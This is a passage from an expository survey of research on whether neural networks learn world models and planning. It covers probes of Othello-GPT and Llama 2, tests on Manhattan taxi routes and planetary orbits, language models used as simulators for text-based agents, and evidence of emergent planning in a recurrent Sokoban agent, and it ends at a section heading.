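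*Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg, 2023) explains why the linear probes had failed. The network records whether a disc belongs to the current player or the opponent, instead of whether it is black or white. Suppose an activation is +1 for the current player's discs and −1 for the opponent's. A black disc then gives +1 on black's turns and −1 on white's, so no fixed weight on that activation can identify black discs throughout the game. When Nanda and colleagues relabelled the discs "mine" and "yours", a linear probe's accuracy rose from 75% to 99.6%. They could also change the network's predictions by adding a single vector at each layer, which left an average of 0.10 errors after flipping a disc and 0.02 after erasing one.

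The reanalysis overturned Li and colleagues' conclusion that the encoding was essentially nonlinear, but it strengthened their main result, because a linear probe is less able to compute the board state on its own. The finding has also held up in larger networks. In *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, Yuan and Søgaard (2025) trained seven language models on the game, including Llama 2 and Qwen2.5. They report up to 99% accuracy in linking the networks' features to the board without supervision, and very similar features across networks.

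### Places and dates in a large language model

Othello-GPT was trained only on Othello games. Gurnee and Tegmark (2023), in *Language Models Represent Space and Time*, looked for a map of the real world in Llama 2, a family of language models that Meta trained on ordinary text. They ran the names of about 40,000 places through the network and trained linear probes to predict each place's latitude and longitude. With the largest version, the probes explained 91% of the variation in position for places around the world, 86% for places in the United States, and 36% for places in New York City. More complex probes were barely more accurate.

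Here, too, the map might have come from the probe rather than the network. If the network recorded only which country each place was in, a probe could learn a latitude and longitude for each country and put every place at its country's centre. It would score well even though the network held no other geographic information. Gurnee and Tegmark tested this by leaving one country at a time out of the probe's training. For each place, they measured the share of other places that the probe put closer to that place's true position than it put the place itself. Random placement would give 50%. This error rose from 7% to 16% for the countries left out. The probe put those countries in roughly the right direction from the others but not in the right position, which Gurnee and Tegmark call weak evidence that the network itself represents space. For boroughs of New York, the error was 43%, only slightly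 better than random.

They also found single neurons that track location or date. In a smaller version of Llama 2, they fixed the activation of one neuron that tracks release dates and asked the model when a famous song, film and book came out. Changing the fixed value changed the predicted decade in all three cases, so the network uses at least some of this information.

Gurnee and Tegmark don't claim to have found a dynamic causal model. The location of Los Angeles doesn't depend on anyone's actions, so even a perfect map of such facts would contain no transitions between states.

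### A street map of Manhattan

Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024) argue in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* that legal predictions are poor evidence of a world model. On a board with seven columns and 1,000 rows, where players drop discs into any column that still has room, a program that picks columns at random, without keeping track of the game, makes a legal move in more than 99% of positions. Telling two positions apart may require looking many moves ahead, until a column fills up in one but not the other.

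Vafa and colleagues applied this idea to Manhattan, which has 4,580 intersections and 9,846 stretches of street. They took the start and end points of real taxi rides, computed routes between them, and wrote each route as a list of compass directions. They trained one network on the shortest routes, another on routes that were shortest under simulated traffic, and a third on random walks through the streets. The first network found the shortest route for 97% of new pairs of points.

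The state here is the current intersection and the destination. The merging test takes two routes to the same state, samples 30 continuations from the network after the first route, and checks that the network gives every direction in them a probability of at least 1% after the second. The network fails the test if any direction falls below 1%. The separation test takes routes to two different states and finds the shortest continuations that are legal from the first state but not from the second. It then measures how many of these the network accepts after the first route and rejects after the second.

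The last three columns below show how often the network completed a valid route when the team forced detours on it. At each step, with the stated probability, they replaced the network's output with the legal direction it ranked least likely. The destination always remained reachable.

| Training routes | Probe finds the intersection | Merging | Separation | No detours | 1% detours | 10% detours | 75% detours |
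|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest | 91% | 10% | 20% | 99% | 66% | 6% | 0% |
| Shortest in traffic | 92% | 5% | 24% | 96% | 64% | 4% | 0% |
| Random walks | 99% | 50% | 100% | 99% | 100% | 100% | 51% |

The shortest routes in the training data average about 40 directions, so at a detour rate of 1%, about a third of routes contain at least one detour. The share of valid routes also fell by about a third, which suggests that a single detour usually made the first network fail.

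The team also tried to draw the map implied by 6,400 routes from the random-walk network. Their algorithm used real streets wherever it could and added a new one only when a direction matched no real street. The resulting map contained streets labelled north-west that ran east, and others that could exist only as flyovers. As a control, the team inserted random errors into correct routes at the same rate as the network's own errors, and the algorithm produced a map much closer to the real one. Occasional slips on an otherwise correct map therefore do not fully explain the network's mistakes.

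These tests are strict, however. If 30 continuations contain 1,000 directions in all, and each direction has an independent 0.1% chance of failing the check, the network fails the merging test 63% of the time, so a score of 50% is compatible with fairly rare inconsistencies. The networks trained on shortest routes were also at a disadvantage. Even a perfect predictor of shortest routes would give almost no probability to most other legal turns, so it would do badly at separating states by which continuations are legal. Its training would also contain no examples of recovering from a wrong turn. The random-walk network was trained on all kinds of routes, so its failures at merging are stronger evidence of an inconsistent map. It still completed every route when one direction in ten was a detour, so an inconsistent map can support fairly reliable navigation.

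The same tests gave different results for the two versions of Othello-GPT. The version trained on random games scored 98% on merging and 100% on separation, while the championship version scored 0% and 27%. With random detours at 10% of moves, the random-game version produced legal games 97% of the time and the championship version 5%. A probe could read the board from the championship version with an error of 9%, so a readable state doesn't guarantee consistent behaviour. It is less clear why the two versions differed, because the random training games were both more varied and more than a hundred times as numerous.

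Vafa and colleagues also tested large language models on puzzles about three people in three seats. GPT-4 solved every puzzle that had enough information to determine the seating. They then gave it two sets of statements that left the same seating arrangements possible, and asked for each set whether five further statements could be true. GPT-4 gave the same five answers for both sets in only 21% of cases. If disagreements were independent, this would mean agreement on about 73% of individual statements. The best model on this test, Qwen 1.5 with 110 billion parameters, scored 53%. These models date from 2023 and 2024, and the results may not hold for later ones.

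### Predicting orbits without Newton's laws

Kepler could predict a planet's position from the shape of its orbit. Newton's laws also explained the orbit through forces, which made them useful for new problems. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) tested whether a network also goes from predicting orbits to learning the forces behind them. They trained a transformer on 10 million simulated solar systems, and its predictions explained more than 99.99% of the variation in the planets' positions.

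They then tested the network's *inductive bias*, the way a learner tends to generalise when the data allow several possibilities. In Newtonian mechanics, the state consists of masses, relative positions and relative velocities. They further trained copies of the network on small sets of examples whose answers were simple functions of this state. If the network generalised by the state, it would give similar answers in similar states. Instead, its answers often differed between similar states, and were often similar between very different states.

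The team also trained it to predict the gravitational force on a planet:

F = G m₁ m₂ / r²

Here m₁ and m₂ are the masses of the planet and the sun, r is the distance between them, and G is a constant. After training on 1% of the forces in our solar system, the network predicted the rest poorly, while a simple method that received the true state predicted them well. On a larger set of solar systems, the team used a program to search for a formula that fit the network's predictions, and it returned a different one for each of five samples, including F ∝ cos(cos(2.19 m₁)). This is good evidence that the network did not use Newton's law, but weaker evidence that it used five separate laws, because a short formula fitted to poor predictions may vary from sample to sample.

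A planet's own mass barely affects its orbit, so the network could hardly have learned the mass from positions. Vafa and colleagues therefore repeated the experiment with pairs of bodies of similar mass, and gave the network two known answers from each orbit before it predicted the rest. The network still did not recover Newton's law.

*From Kepler to Newton*, a reply from 2026, traces the failure partly to how much of the past the network receives. In a simpler setting with a single time scale, *From Kepler to Newton* (2026) reports that a network that sees only the last two positions learns a Newtonian model, while one with a long record learns a Keplerian one. The arithmetic suggests why. For short, equal time steps Δt, with x for position and a for acceleration:

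next x ≈ 2 × current x − previous x + a Δt²

A planet that moves from position 10 to 12 in one time step would reach 14 in the next if no force acted on it. To predict the next position from only those two, a network has to compute how far gravity pulls the planet away from 14, which requires the acceleration. If it has a long record of positions, it can instead fit an ellipse and continue along it. The original finding therefore holds for the setup that Vafa and colleagues tested, but it doesn't show that transformers can't learn Newtonian mechanics from orbits.

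The 2025 study also qualifies the Othello results. The team gave each board a random label of 0 or 1, trained networks on 100 labelled games at a time, and checked whether the networks gave the same label to different games that led to the same board. A transformer that had already learned Othello scored 0.70 on this test, no better than one without that training (0.71), and it was worse at telling different boards apart (0.62 compared with 0.84). After learning Othello, four other types of network got better at treating equal boards alike but worse at telling different boards apart, clearly so in three cases and less so in the fourth.

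This result is compatible with the earlier probes. A code that makes each square easy to read helps with tasks that add up squares, but random labels for whole boards have no such pattern. However, the networks that did better on this test also learned simple functions of the board better, such as which colour had more discs. When trained to output the whole board, networks often got some squares wrong but still produced a board with the right legal moves. They seem to carry over what they need for predicting legal moves more reliably than they carry over the full board.

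### States, transitions and their use

Othello-GPT represents the board and uses that representation to predict legal moves, but the evidence that it represents transitions is less direct. Nanda and colleagues could decode from its activations which discs the latest move had flipped, and changing this information in the activations also changed the network's predictions. With a probe, someone can therefore add a candidate move to the input and decode the resulting board, which is what a planner would need from a transition function. But the network receives the move before it represents the result. To predict legal moves, it needs to determine whether a move would flip at least one disc, but not what the whole board would look like afterwards. None of these experiments shows that the network compares the boards that different moves would lead to.

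The evidence for large language models is thinner. Llama 2 represents places and dates, and in at least one test it used the dates, but neither representation involves actions. GPT-4's puzzle answers show that it could solve a problem without consistently tracking the possible arrangements. *From Word to World* (2025) reports that language models can maintain a coherent state over long interactions after further training on how text environments respond to actions, provided the training covers the environment well. This is evidence of what the models can learn, but it doesn't show what they have already learned from ordinary training on text. *Toward Consistent World Models with Multi-Token Prediction and Latent Semantic Enhancement* (2026) says that transformers with such representations are often reactive rather than predictive, and that the debate is unresolved.

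### Partial models or collections of heuristics?

These results could mean that the networks have models, but coarser ones than the researchers were looking for. Every model leaves something out, and Grimm and colleagues showed that a planner can succeed with a model that is wrong about many transitions, as long as the errors don't affect the values it needs. Similarly, a network trained to predict legal moves doesn't need to distinguish two boards that allow the same moves now and later. An ellipse is also a good model for predicting an orbit.

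The competing view is that the networks have learned *heuristics*, separate rules that each work in some situations and don't draw on a common state. Vafa and colleagues favour this explanation of their orbit and Othello results. They cite two 2024 analyses that found "bags of heuristics" in networks' internal computations, one by jylin04 and colleagues of an Othello network and one by Nikankin and colleagues of language models doing arithmetic.

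A network can use both a model of the board and a simpler rule, as Othello-GPT apparently does. Late in a game of Othello, most empty squares are legal moves, so a simple rule about empty squares and their neighbours may be enough to predict them. Nanda and colleagues found that, from about the middle of the game, Othello-GPT often had the right legal moves at an earlier layer than the complete board, which suggests such a shortcut. But when they altered the network's internal representation of the board in late positions, its predictions still followed the altered board, with 0.11 errors on average.

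The views imply different patterns of error. A partial model should make the same mistake whenever the environment is in the same state, however it got there, while a set of heuristics can give different answers depending on the route or the wording. By this standard, the Othello-GPT trained on random games has something close to a consistent model of the board, while the taxi networks and GPT-4 on the seating puzzles look more like collections of heuristics. A planner that relied on such heuristics could prefer one of two routes to the same intersection because the network predicted different streets ahead, even though the streets are the same.

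## Can a language model simulate an environment for an agent?

The networks in the previous section acquired information about an environment while learning to predict text. A language model can also simulate an environment directly, by taking an agent's action as input and writing how the environment would respond.

This takes little adaptation, because an agent and a text environment exchange messages, and a record of their messages already looks like a dialogue. The model receives the dialogue so far, ending with the agent's latest action, and predicts the reply token by token:

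P(observation | history, action) = P(token 1 | history, action) × P(token 2 | history, action, token 1) × …

When a language model simulates an environment, it uses next-token prediction to predict the next state, or more exactly the next observation, since the text rarely describes the whole state. The problem with the braking data need not arise here, because no hidden hazard could have influenced the recorded agent's actions if the agent saw only the text that the model also receives.

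An agent can use such a model in three ways, which make different demands on it:

- **Checking an action before taking it.** The model has to be right about one outcome.
- **Generating training experience.** The agent practises inside the model, as Dreamer does, so the model has to stay consistent over a long sequence.
- **Searching over predicted outcomes.** The model has to get the differences between actions right, and a search tends to find its mistakes.

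Yang (2026) argues in *World Models as an Intermediary between Agents and the Real World* that simulation is most valuable where real actions are slow, expensive or risky. An agent that learns to build machine-learning systems may wait hours for the result of one action, and an agent that practises on a live user account could move someone's money.

### Five text environments

The most thorough test so far is *From Word to World*, a December 2025 study by Li, Wang and colleagues. They prompted existing language models with and without three worked examples. They also fine-tuned two small open models, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, by training them further on records of the environments. Most of these records came from GPT-4o acting as the agent, with 40,000 runs each for the household, laboratory and text-game environments and 70,000 for shopping. The table shows how often a model's prediction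 matched the environment's reply exactly, including whether the task was complete.

| Environment | Best prompted model, no examples | Best prompted model, three examples | Fine-tuned Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld (household chores) | 65% | 77% | 99.9% |
| SciWorld (laboratory experiments) | 57% | 73% | 99% |
| TextWorld (text adventure games) | 18% | 49% | 71% |
| WebShop (finding and buying a product) | 59% | 66% | 79% |
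| StableToolBench (replies from online services) | 0% | 0% | 49% |

The fine-tuned Llama scored within two points of Qwen everywhere. Part of the gap between prompting and fine-tuning probably comes from wording. A model that outputs "The door is open" gets no credit if the environment's output is "The door is now open". But fine-tuning also teaches rules that general knowledge doesn't supply. In one ALFWorld run, the fine-tuned model correctly predicted that the agent's command "Take pillow 1" would do nothing, because the environment accepts only commands of the form "take pillow 1 from bed 1".

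The household and laboratory figures also depend on the model having a full description of the starting state, which the agent did not get. The description included the contents of every closed cabinet, so the model had to keep track of objects, which is easier than guessing where they are. No such description is possible in StableToolBench. In response to a request for the codes of Japanese banks, the real service listed AEON Bank with the code AEONJPJ1XXX, while the model made up a "Yamato Bank" with the code 12345678.

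The environments also differed in how much data they needed. Accuracy levelled off after about 20,000 runs in the first three and about 70,000 in WebShop. In StableToolBench it was still rising at 160,000 examples.

### Do the predictions hold up over a whole task?

Li and colleagues then let seven language-model agents carry out whole tasks inside the fine-tuned models. Afterwards they replayed the agents' actions in the real environment, meaning the original benchmark program, not an actual kitchen or shop. The agent had chosen those actions while seeing only predicted observations, so the replay tests a plan made entirely inside the model. These are averages over the seven agents, with the Qwen model:

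| Environment | Success in the real environment | Success inside the model | Success when replayed | Replayed ÷ real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld | 62% | 58% | 59% | 0.96 |
| SciWorld | 45% | 42% | 41% | 0.91 |
| TextWorld | 99% | 100% | 92% | 0.92 |
| WebShop | 30% | 22% | 20% | 0.67 |

In the first three environments, plans made in the model worked almost as often as acting in the real environment. This is surprising for TextWorld, where the model matched only 71% of replies exactly. If every mismatch ruined the plan, only 3% of ten-step plans could work. Most mismatches must therefore have been differences in wording or details that didn't affect the task, much like the errors that value equivalence permits. WebShop had higher one-step accuracy (79%), but its plans worked much less often relative to acting in the real environment, so its errors were more harmful to the plans.

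The ratio compares totals, so it could be 1 even if the agent solved different tasks in each condition. The simulated success rate can also be too high, because the model itself determines whether a task has succeeded. GPT-4o-mini completed every TextWorld game simulated by the Qwen model, but only 69% of its plans worked in the real game.

The damage in WebShop comes mainly from the search page. An agent types a query, and the site returns products from its catalogue. The rules of the site don't determine which products exist, so the model has to remember or invent them. If the agent then picks an invented product, the rest of its plan is useless in the real shop. Starting the simulation from real search results raised GPT-4o's ratio from 0.56 to nearly 1. Later pages depend much more on what the agent has already seen. This suggests that the agent could search the real site and simulate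 the purchase, since a search takes little effort and does no harm, while a real purchase can't be undone.

The models were also less reliable for agents that behaved unlike GPT-4o, whose runs were used as training data. GPT-4o-mini's ratio in WebShop was 0.16 with the Qwen model and zero with the Llama model. To test whether more varied data would help, the team trained one SciWorld model on 4,000 runs by GPT-4o and another on 1,000 runs from each of four agents. GPT-4o-mini, which was not one of those four, had a ratio of 0.49 with the first model and 0.81 with the second. But across the four agents whose runs were in neither training set, replayed plans succeeded in 33.3% of tasks with the first model and 33.7% with the second. This is weaker evidence than Li and colleagues' conclusion that varied behaviour is crucial would suggest.

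The ALFWorld models also handled new room layouts and new types of room, with average ratios of 0.94 to 0.97. They received a description of each new layout, so these results show that they could apply the rules in an unfamiliar home but don't show that they could predict what it contained.

### Did the agents do better?

A faithful simulator is only worth having if agents benefit from it in the real environment. In WebShop, the task ends when the agent pays, whether or not it has chosen the right product. The researchers had the agent ask the model what would happen before paying. If the model predicted success, the agent paid, and otherwise it went on shopping, up to a maximum number of checks. These success rates are from the real environment:

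| Agent | No checks | Up to 2 | Up to 10 | Up to 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4-turbo | 17.7% | 33.3% | 29.4% | 25.6% |
| GPT-4o | 29.4% | 32.4% | 34.9% | 36.7% |
| GPT-5 | 51.0% | 53.3% | 53.3% | 51.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 61.0% | 62.0% | 64.0% | 62.0% |

All seven agents improved at every limit, so chance is unlikely to explain the overall effect. But many of the individual gains are small. With at most 200 test tasks, a success rate near 30% has a standard error of at least three points.

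More checks did not always help. Li and colleagues suggest that repeated checks change the dialogue and push the agent towards unusual actions. Model exploitation may also contribute, because every extra check is another chance for the model to approve a bad purchase.

The second experiment used the model to generate training data. The team fine-tuned an agent on 1,000 successful runs from either the real environment or the model, then tested it in the real environment. The simulated runs were about as useful as the real ones in both SciWorld and WebShop. But the model had learned from 40,000 real runs in SciWorld and 70,000 in WebShop, so generating another 1,000 did not save any real experience. It would do so only if someone used it to generate far more data or to train many agents.

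In the third experiment, the agent's own network first learned to predict the environment's replies, then learned to act, and then improved through reinforcement learning in the real environment. The ICLR 2026 version of *From Word to World* reports a gain of 15% in SciWorld over an agent that skipped the first stage. The agent that learned to predict never practised in a simulation. Learning to predict seems to have been useful preparation for learning to act, as with Dreamer 4's policy, which improved when it started from the world model's codes. The agent that skipped the first stage also trained on less data, which may account for some of the gain.

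### One model as both agent and simulator

Checking one purchase takes a single prediction, but searching through possible futures takes many. *Reasoning with Language Model is Planning with World Model* (Hao, Gu and colleagues, 2023) introduces RAP, a system that uses one prompt to get possible actions from a language model and another to get the same model's prediction of the next state. RAP uses Monte Carlo tree search, as MuZero does, to choose which futures to explore.

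In Blocksworld, a puzzle about stacking blocks in a required order, the search repeats these steps:

1. It follows the most promising branch of the tree to a predicted arrangement of the blocks.
2. A program lists the moves that the rules allow in that arrangement.
3. The language model predicts how each move would change the blocks, and the program updates its list of facts about them.
4. Each move receives a reward, based on how likely the language model considers it and how many of the goal's conditions the new arrangement meets.
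5. The search continues to the end of a possible plan and passes the rewards back up the branch.

Like MuZero's search, RAP's gives a bonus to actions it has rarely tried, but the size of RAP's bonus doesn't depend on the probability the model assigns to the action.

RAP solved 64% of puzzles that needed two, four or six steps. Its underlying model, LLaMA-33B, almost always failed when it simply wrote out its reasoning. With RAP, LLaMA-33B also beat GPT-4 writing out its reasoning, by 33% in relative terms. But the program supplied the legal moves and compared each arrangement with the goal, so the 64% measures the whole system, and we can't tell from it how much of the success came from the model's predictions.

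In arithmetic problems there is no such program. A state is the set of values worked out so far, and an action is the next sub-question. RAP samples several answers to each sub-question and uses the share that agree as a confidence score, so eight identical answers out of ten give 0.8. This catches random slips, but a mistake the model makes every time gets a high score, and RAP gets no outside feedback while it searches.

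WebDreamer, a system by Yu Gu and colleagues, simulates actions on websites before taking them, since a real action may submit a form or buy something. A language model proposes several actions, describes the page likely to follow each, and evaluates which action brings the goal closer. The agent carries out that action, reads the real page, and repeats the process, much as in model predictive control. *Agentic vs. Parametric World Models* (Song and Cai, 2026) classifies WebDreamer's simulator as a prompted model without learned dynamics or an explicit state. The simulator therefore relies on the language model's existing knowledge of websites.

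### Models written as programs

A language model can also write the simulator. WorldCoder, a 2024 system by Hao Tang, Darren Key and Kevin Ellis, does this by writing a program from the agent's experience and then planning with it. The idea works like this:

1. The agent records what happens when it acts.
2. The language model writes a program that takes a state and an action and returns the next state.
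3. The agent runs the program on the recorded steps and sends any wrong predictions back to the language model, which corrects the code.
4. A planner searches for a good course of action by running the program.
5. If the real environment does something the program did not predict, the agent adds that step to its records and the language model revises the code again.

A program gives the same answer every time and takes very little computing time. People can also read it and see which rule is wrong. But many programs can fit the same records. Suppose an agent has opened a door five times, each time carrying a key and nothing else, and has failed whenever its hands were empty. One program opens the door if the agent has the key, while another opens it if the agent is carrying anything at all. Both reproduce every recorded step, but the second will wrongly predict that the door opens when the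 agent arrives with only a lamp. Correcting one line then fixes the error for every door.

Yang describes Meta's 2025 Code World Model as predicting what a piece of code will do without running it. Its environment is the computer, and its state includes the values of the program's variables. If x is 3 and the next line sets x to 2x + 1, the model should predict that x becomes 7. Running the code would give the answer with certainty, so the prediction is most useful when running the code would be slow or risky. WorldCoder has a similar name but instead writes code for a computer to run.

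### How the simulators fail

These designs tend to go wrong in different ways, and the remedy depends on how the failure comes to light.

| Simulator | Typical failure | What can expose it |
|---|---|---|
| Prompted language model | Invents a state and builds later predictions on it | A real observation |
| Fine-tuned language model | Lacks rules for situations that were rare in its training data | An agent that behaves differently |
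| Program | Fits all past steps but not a new case | A single wrong prediction |

Song and Cai give an example of the first failure. An agent tries to open a door and wrongly assumes that it has opened. The agent then plans a route through the next room, and every later step is wrong. In RAP, the program that lists legal moves can't prevent this kind of error, because it works from the arrangement of blocks that the language model predicts. If the prediction leaves out a block that sits on top of another, the program will list picking up the lower block as legal. The search may even rank this future higher, since an impossible shortcut can reach the goal sooner.

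Missing rules are harder to notice because the prediction can be sensible. For example, nothing in everyday experience suggests that "Take pillow 1" should fail. Any simulator can also fail in the other ways. A program can lack a rule, and the fine-tuned model in WebShop invented products.

### Correcting invented states

Song and Cai combine a language model with a small network that learns the environment's true transitions. Their tasks are graphs of connected items, such as the steps of a workflow, and each item is pending, active, completed, failed or skipped. At each decision:

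1. The small network predicts the result of every available action and estimates its risk and value.
2. The language model receives a shortlist of the most valuable and the riskiest actions, with their predicted results.
3. It picks an action and makes its own prediction of the result.
4. The system compares the two predictions. If they differ a lot, it shows the language model the discrepancy and asks it to revise its prediction or its action. If they differ moderately, it treats the action as riskier.
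5. The agent considers safer alternatives if the risk is high, then acts and observes the true state.

The comparison looks at which items each prediction changes:

agreement = items that both predictions change ÷ items that either prediction changes

If the language model predicts that items A, B and C will change and the network predicts that B, C and D will, the agreement is 2/4, or 0.5. The formula doesn't account for what the items change to. If one predicts that a step will be completed and the other predicts that it will fail, the agreement is still perfect.

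In the main test, which used a program that imitates GPT-4o-mini, including its mistakes, the success rate was 83.8%, compared with 66.8% for an agent that replans without the network. With the real GPT-4o-mini, both versions succeeded in 100% of completed runs on the same four benchmarks. The correction still reduced the share of wrongly predicted items from 17.6% to 3.5%, but used about 20% more tokens. A separate live test on one of these benchmarks showed a gain from 75.5% to 79.5%.

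The team also tested the real GPT-4o-mini on a task that required following links in a database of facts. The correction raised its success rate from 83.3% to 87.2% but used 75% more tokens. Without the correction, GPT-4o-mini still solved most of the tasks, even though it got 89% of its predicted statuses wrong. An agent that sees the true state after every action can evidently succeed with very poor predictions.

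### Reading the rules instead of learning them

Sometimes an agent doesn't have to learn an environment's rules, because it can read them in the source code. Zhang, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *Do We Still Need Reinforcement Learning When We Can Read the World Model?*, call such code a *readable world model*. They gave it to Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, running GPT-6 Astra. Codex reads how actions affect states and rewards, then writes a policy, a program that chooses actions. It can test and revise the policy using the environment or a fixed set of recordings. The finished policy runs without the language model.

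The team reports that, with much less experience, these policies matched or outperformed conventional reinforcement learning on a range of benchmarks, including grid worlds, simulated control and team combat in *StarCraft*. In some tasks Codex needed no trials. The researchers tested the policies in the real environments, using random starting conditions that Codex had not seen, and did not show it the scores.

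This removes the need for reinforcement learning on the task itself, but it depends on a correct model that somebody else wrote. It is closer to solving the Bellman equation with known probabilities than to learning from experience, except that Codex reads the code instead of calculating exhaustively. GPT-6 Astra's training data may also have included these well-known benchmarks. To isolate the effect of the source code, Zhang and colleagues also had Codex write policies without it, and they report that access helped. A kitchen has no source code, and real online shops rarely publish theirs, so an agent in those environments would first have to infer the rules, as WorldCoder does, and could get them wrong.

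### Agents that learn in their own latent predictions

Text and code leave out much of what a camera captures. *Vision-Language Agents Can Learn in Their Own Latent Worlds* (Li, Bai and colleagues, 2026) introduces DWELL, which turns a vision-language model into both a world model and a policy. DWELL keeps the original network, Qwen2.5-VL-3B, fixed and adds two small sets of weights to adapt it to the two roles, so the policy can act directly on the codes that the world model predicts.

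Like DreamerV3, DWELL learns to predict its latent states without seeing the new image. It keeps the states tied to what the images show by linking them to the codes of V-JEPA 2's encoder instead of reconstructing images. The reward predictor learns from states that the model has predicted up to several steps ahead, so its training includes the kind of errors that occur in rollouts. The policy then trains on imagined rollouts with PPO before collecting new experience in the real environment, and the cycle repeats.

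The table gives success rates in the real environments, which are themselves simulated games and homes. All four agents started from the same vision-language model and had the same amount of interaction. GRPO is a model-free method that compares several attempts at the same task.

| Method | Sokoban | Frozen Lake | Navigation | Manipulation | Household tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO, no world model | 29% | 22% | 28% | 7% | 6% |
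| GRPO, no world model | 21% | 19% | 73% | 17% | 10% |
| Adapted LeWM | 44% | 29% | 29% | 4% | 13% |
| DWELL | 53% | 51% | 39% | 21% | 18% |

DWELL averages about 36%, compared with 28% for GRPO. The published average for DWELL is 38% because it uses 28% for manipulation, but the four manipulation tasks average only 21%. DWELL did best on the two puzzles, where a wrong move can make success impossible and looking ahead should matter most. In navigation, GRPO was far ahead without a world model. The manipulation results varied so much between the three training runs that they are weak evidence of which method is better. The comparison with PPO is the closest test of imagined practice because DWELL and PPO use the same learning rule, but DWELL also benefits from V-JEPA 2's codes. Claude Sonnet 4.5 averaged 60% on these tasks without training on them, so using a larger pretrained model helped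 more than practice in a small model's predictions.

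## Can a network learn to plan without being given a planner?

MuZero, LeWM and RAP plan because somebody wrote a search procedure and connected it to a model. A model-free agent has no such procedure. Its network receives an observation, runs a fixed series of calculations and outputs an action. Those calculations could still come to include planning if planning earned more reward during training. The model-recovery theorem doesn't establish whether this happens, because a policy can encode an environment's dynamics without using them to compare possible futures.

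### Planning or a good habit?

In the puzzle game Sokoban, the player must push boxes onto targets and can't pull them, so a box in a corner stays there and the level may be lost. An agent that keeps boxes out of corners may be predicting this, or it may just have learned a habit of avoiding corners, without predicting anything. The two kinds of agent behave alike on levels where the habit works.

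For this reason, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, define planning by what goes on inside the agent. An agent plans if it:

- forms plans, meaning sequences of possible future actions;
- evaluates them by predicting their consequences;
- acts under their influence.

As with the board in Othello-GPT, researchers have to edit the agent's internal representation to test whether the agent uses the information a probe can read from it. A probe may be able to predict the next five turns of a robot that always turns right at a wall, even though the robot doesn't compare possible moves.

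The hardest part to establish is that the network evaluates plans. *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* (Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes having a plan from *search*, in which an agent generates several complete or partial plans, predicts their outcomes and picks the best. An agent could have a plan that guides its actions without having searched for it.

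### An agent that gets better with time to think

The evidence on Sokoban begins with Guez, Mirza and colleagues (2019), in *An Investigation of Model-Free Planning*. They judged planning by behaviour, expecting a planner to cope with new situations, learn from fairly little data and do better when it has more time. They objected to definitions based only on mechanism, because these might exclude a network that imitates a planner almost perfectly.

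The agent, called DRC, has a recurrent network laid out like the board. In the version that later researchers examined, each of three layers keeps 32 numbers for every square and updates them mainly from the neighbouring squares. The network runs through all three layers three times before each move, and each run is called a *tick*. It has no separate transition model and no search procedure, and it learned by ordinary model-free reinforcement learning.

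After a billion steps of training, DRC solved 99% of new levels of the standard difficulty. I2A, an agent built around forward simulations, solved 84% in the same comparison, though its designers had reported 90% under somewhat different conditions. DRC had trained on levels with four boxes, and its success rate fell by only 3.5% on levels with seven.

Guez and colleagues then made trained agents stand still for up to ten steps at the start of a level. This raised success on medium-difficulty levels by about 5%, but a simpler recurrent network without the board layout did not improve. The gain suggests a step-by-step calculation, since a lookup table would give the same answer however long it had. But that calculation may not be planning, because a network that passes information from square to square might need a few extra steps just to take in the whole board.

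### Reading a plan and changing it

Bush and colleagues trained linear probes on a DRC agent's activations to predict, for each square, the direction from which the agent would next step onto it and the direction in which the agent would next push a box off it. Each prediction was one of the four directions or "never". A probe received only the 32 numbers that one layer stored for the square it was predicting for.

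Most squares never have a box on them again, so plain accuracy would be misleading. If "never" were right for 90% of squares, a probe that always answered "never" would be 90% accurate. Bush and colleagues instead used the macro F1 score, which scores each of the five answers separately and averages the results. That probe would score 0.19. According to *Interpreting planning in model-free RL*, a post that summarises the work, the actual probes scored above 0.8 for the agent's moves and above 0.86 for the boxes. Probes given the raw board instead of the activations scored about 0.2 and 0.25 respectively.

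The team could now draw the agent's plan as arrows on the board and watch it develop. While the agent was made to stand still for five steps, or 15 ticks, the arrows matched its later behaviour increasingly closely. Several routes grew at once, forward from boxes and backward from targets. In one level, the agent first planned to push a box along a corridor by the shortest route. That route was impossible because the box would have blocked the agent from reaching the square it next had to push from. The agent then switched to another route. In another level, it first planned to push two boxes to the same target, then reassigned one.

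These revisions are what we would expect if the agent were evaluating its plans, but the team found them by inspecting individual levels, and they don't show how the agent recognised a bad route. The evidence that plans influence behaviour is stronger. Bush and colleagues built levels with a short route and a long one, where the agent normally took the short one. They edited the activations to mark squares on the short route as "never" and to add an arrow at the start of the long route, leaving the agent to work out the rest of the long route. The table shows how often the agent solved the level by the long route after these edits and after edits of similar size in random directions.

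| Layer edited | Agent's own route | Random edit | Box's route | Random edit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95% | 34% | 56% | 32% |
| 2 | 90% | 30% | 73% | 31% |
| 3 | 99% | 28% | 81% | 4% |

The results for random edits varied widely, so the comparison for boxes in the first layer is weak. The other results are hard to explain unless the agent uses the arrows to decide where to go. The arrows also appeared at about the same point in training as the agent began to benefit from extra thinking time.

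### Pacing up and down

Taufeeque and colleagues trained their own DRC agent and tested it on harder levels. Their probe predicted at least 90% of box movements 50 steps before they happened. When they edited the agent's plan to send a box in a particular direction, the agent moved it that way in 49% of cases. It tended not to when the new direction would have left a box stuck. The figure rose to 82.5% when the team counted an edit as successful if the agent followed any of the three alternative directions.

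They also explained why the agent sometimes walks in a circle without touching a box, although every step reduces its reward. Its plans had an F1 score of 51% when it started to circle, compared with 68% at the same point in other episodes, and they improved about 60% faster during the circling. If the agent first had to stand still for six steps, about three quarters of the early circles disappeared. It seems to have learned from reward alone to put off moves it can't undo until its plan is good enough.

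Taufeeque and colleagues doubted that the agent searches, although this behavior looks like deliberation. They could not find a value for each candidate plan in the agent's activations. Extra time also did not help most on the levels where A*, a standard search algorithm, had to examine the most positions. They had low confidence in this conclusion, and their next study partly revised it.

### How the network builds a route

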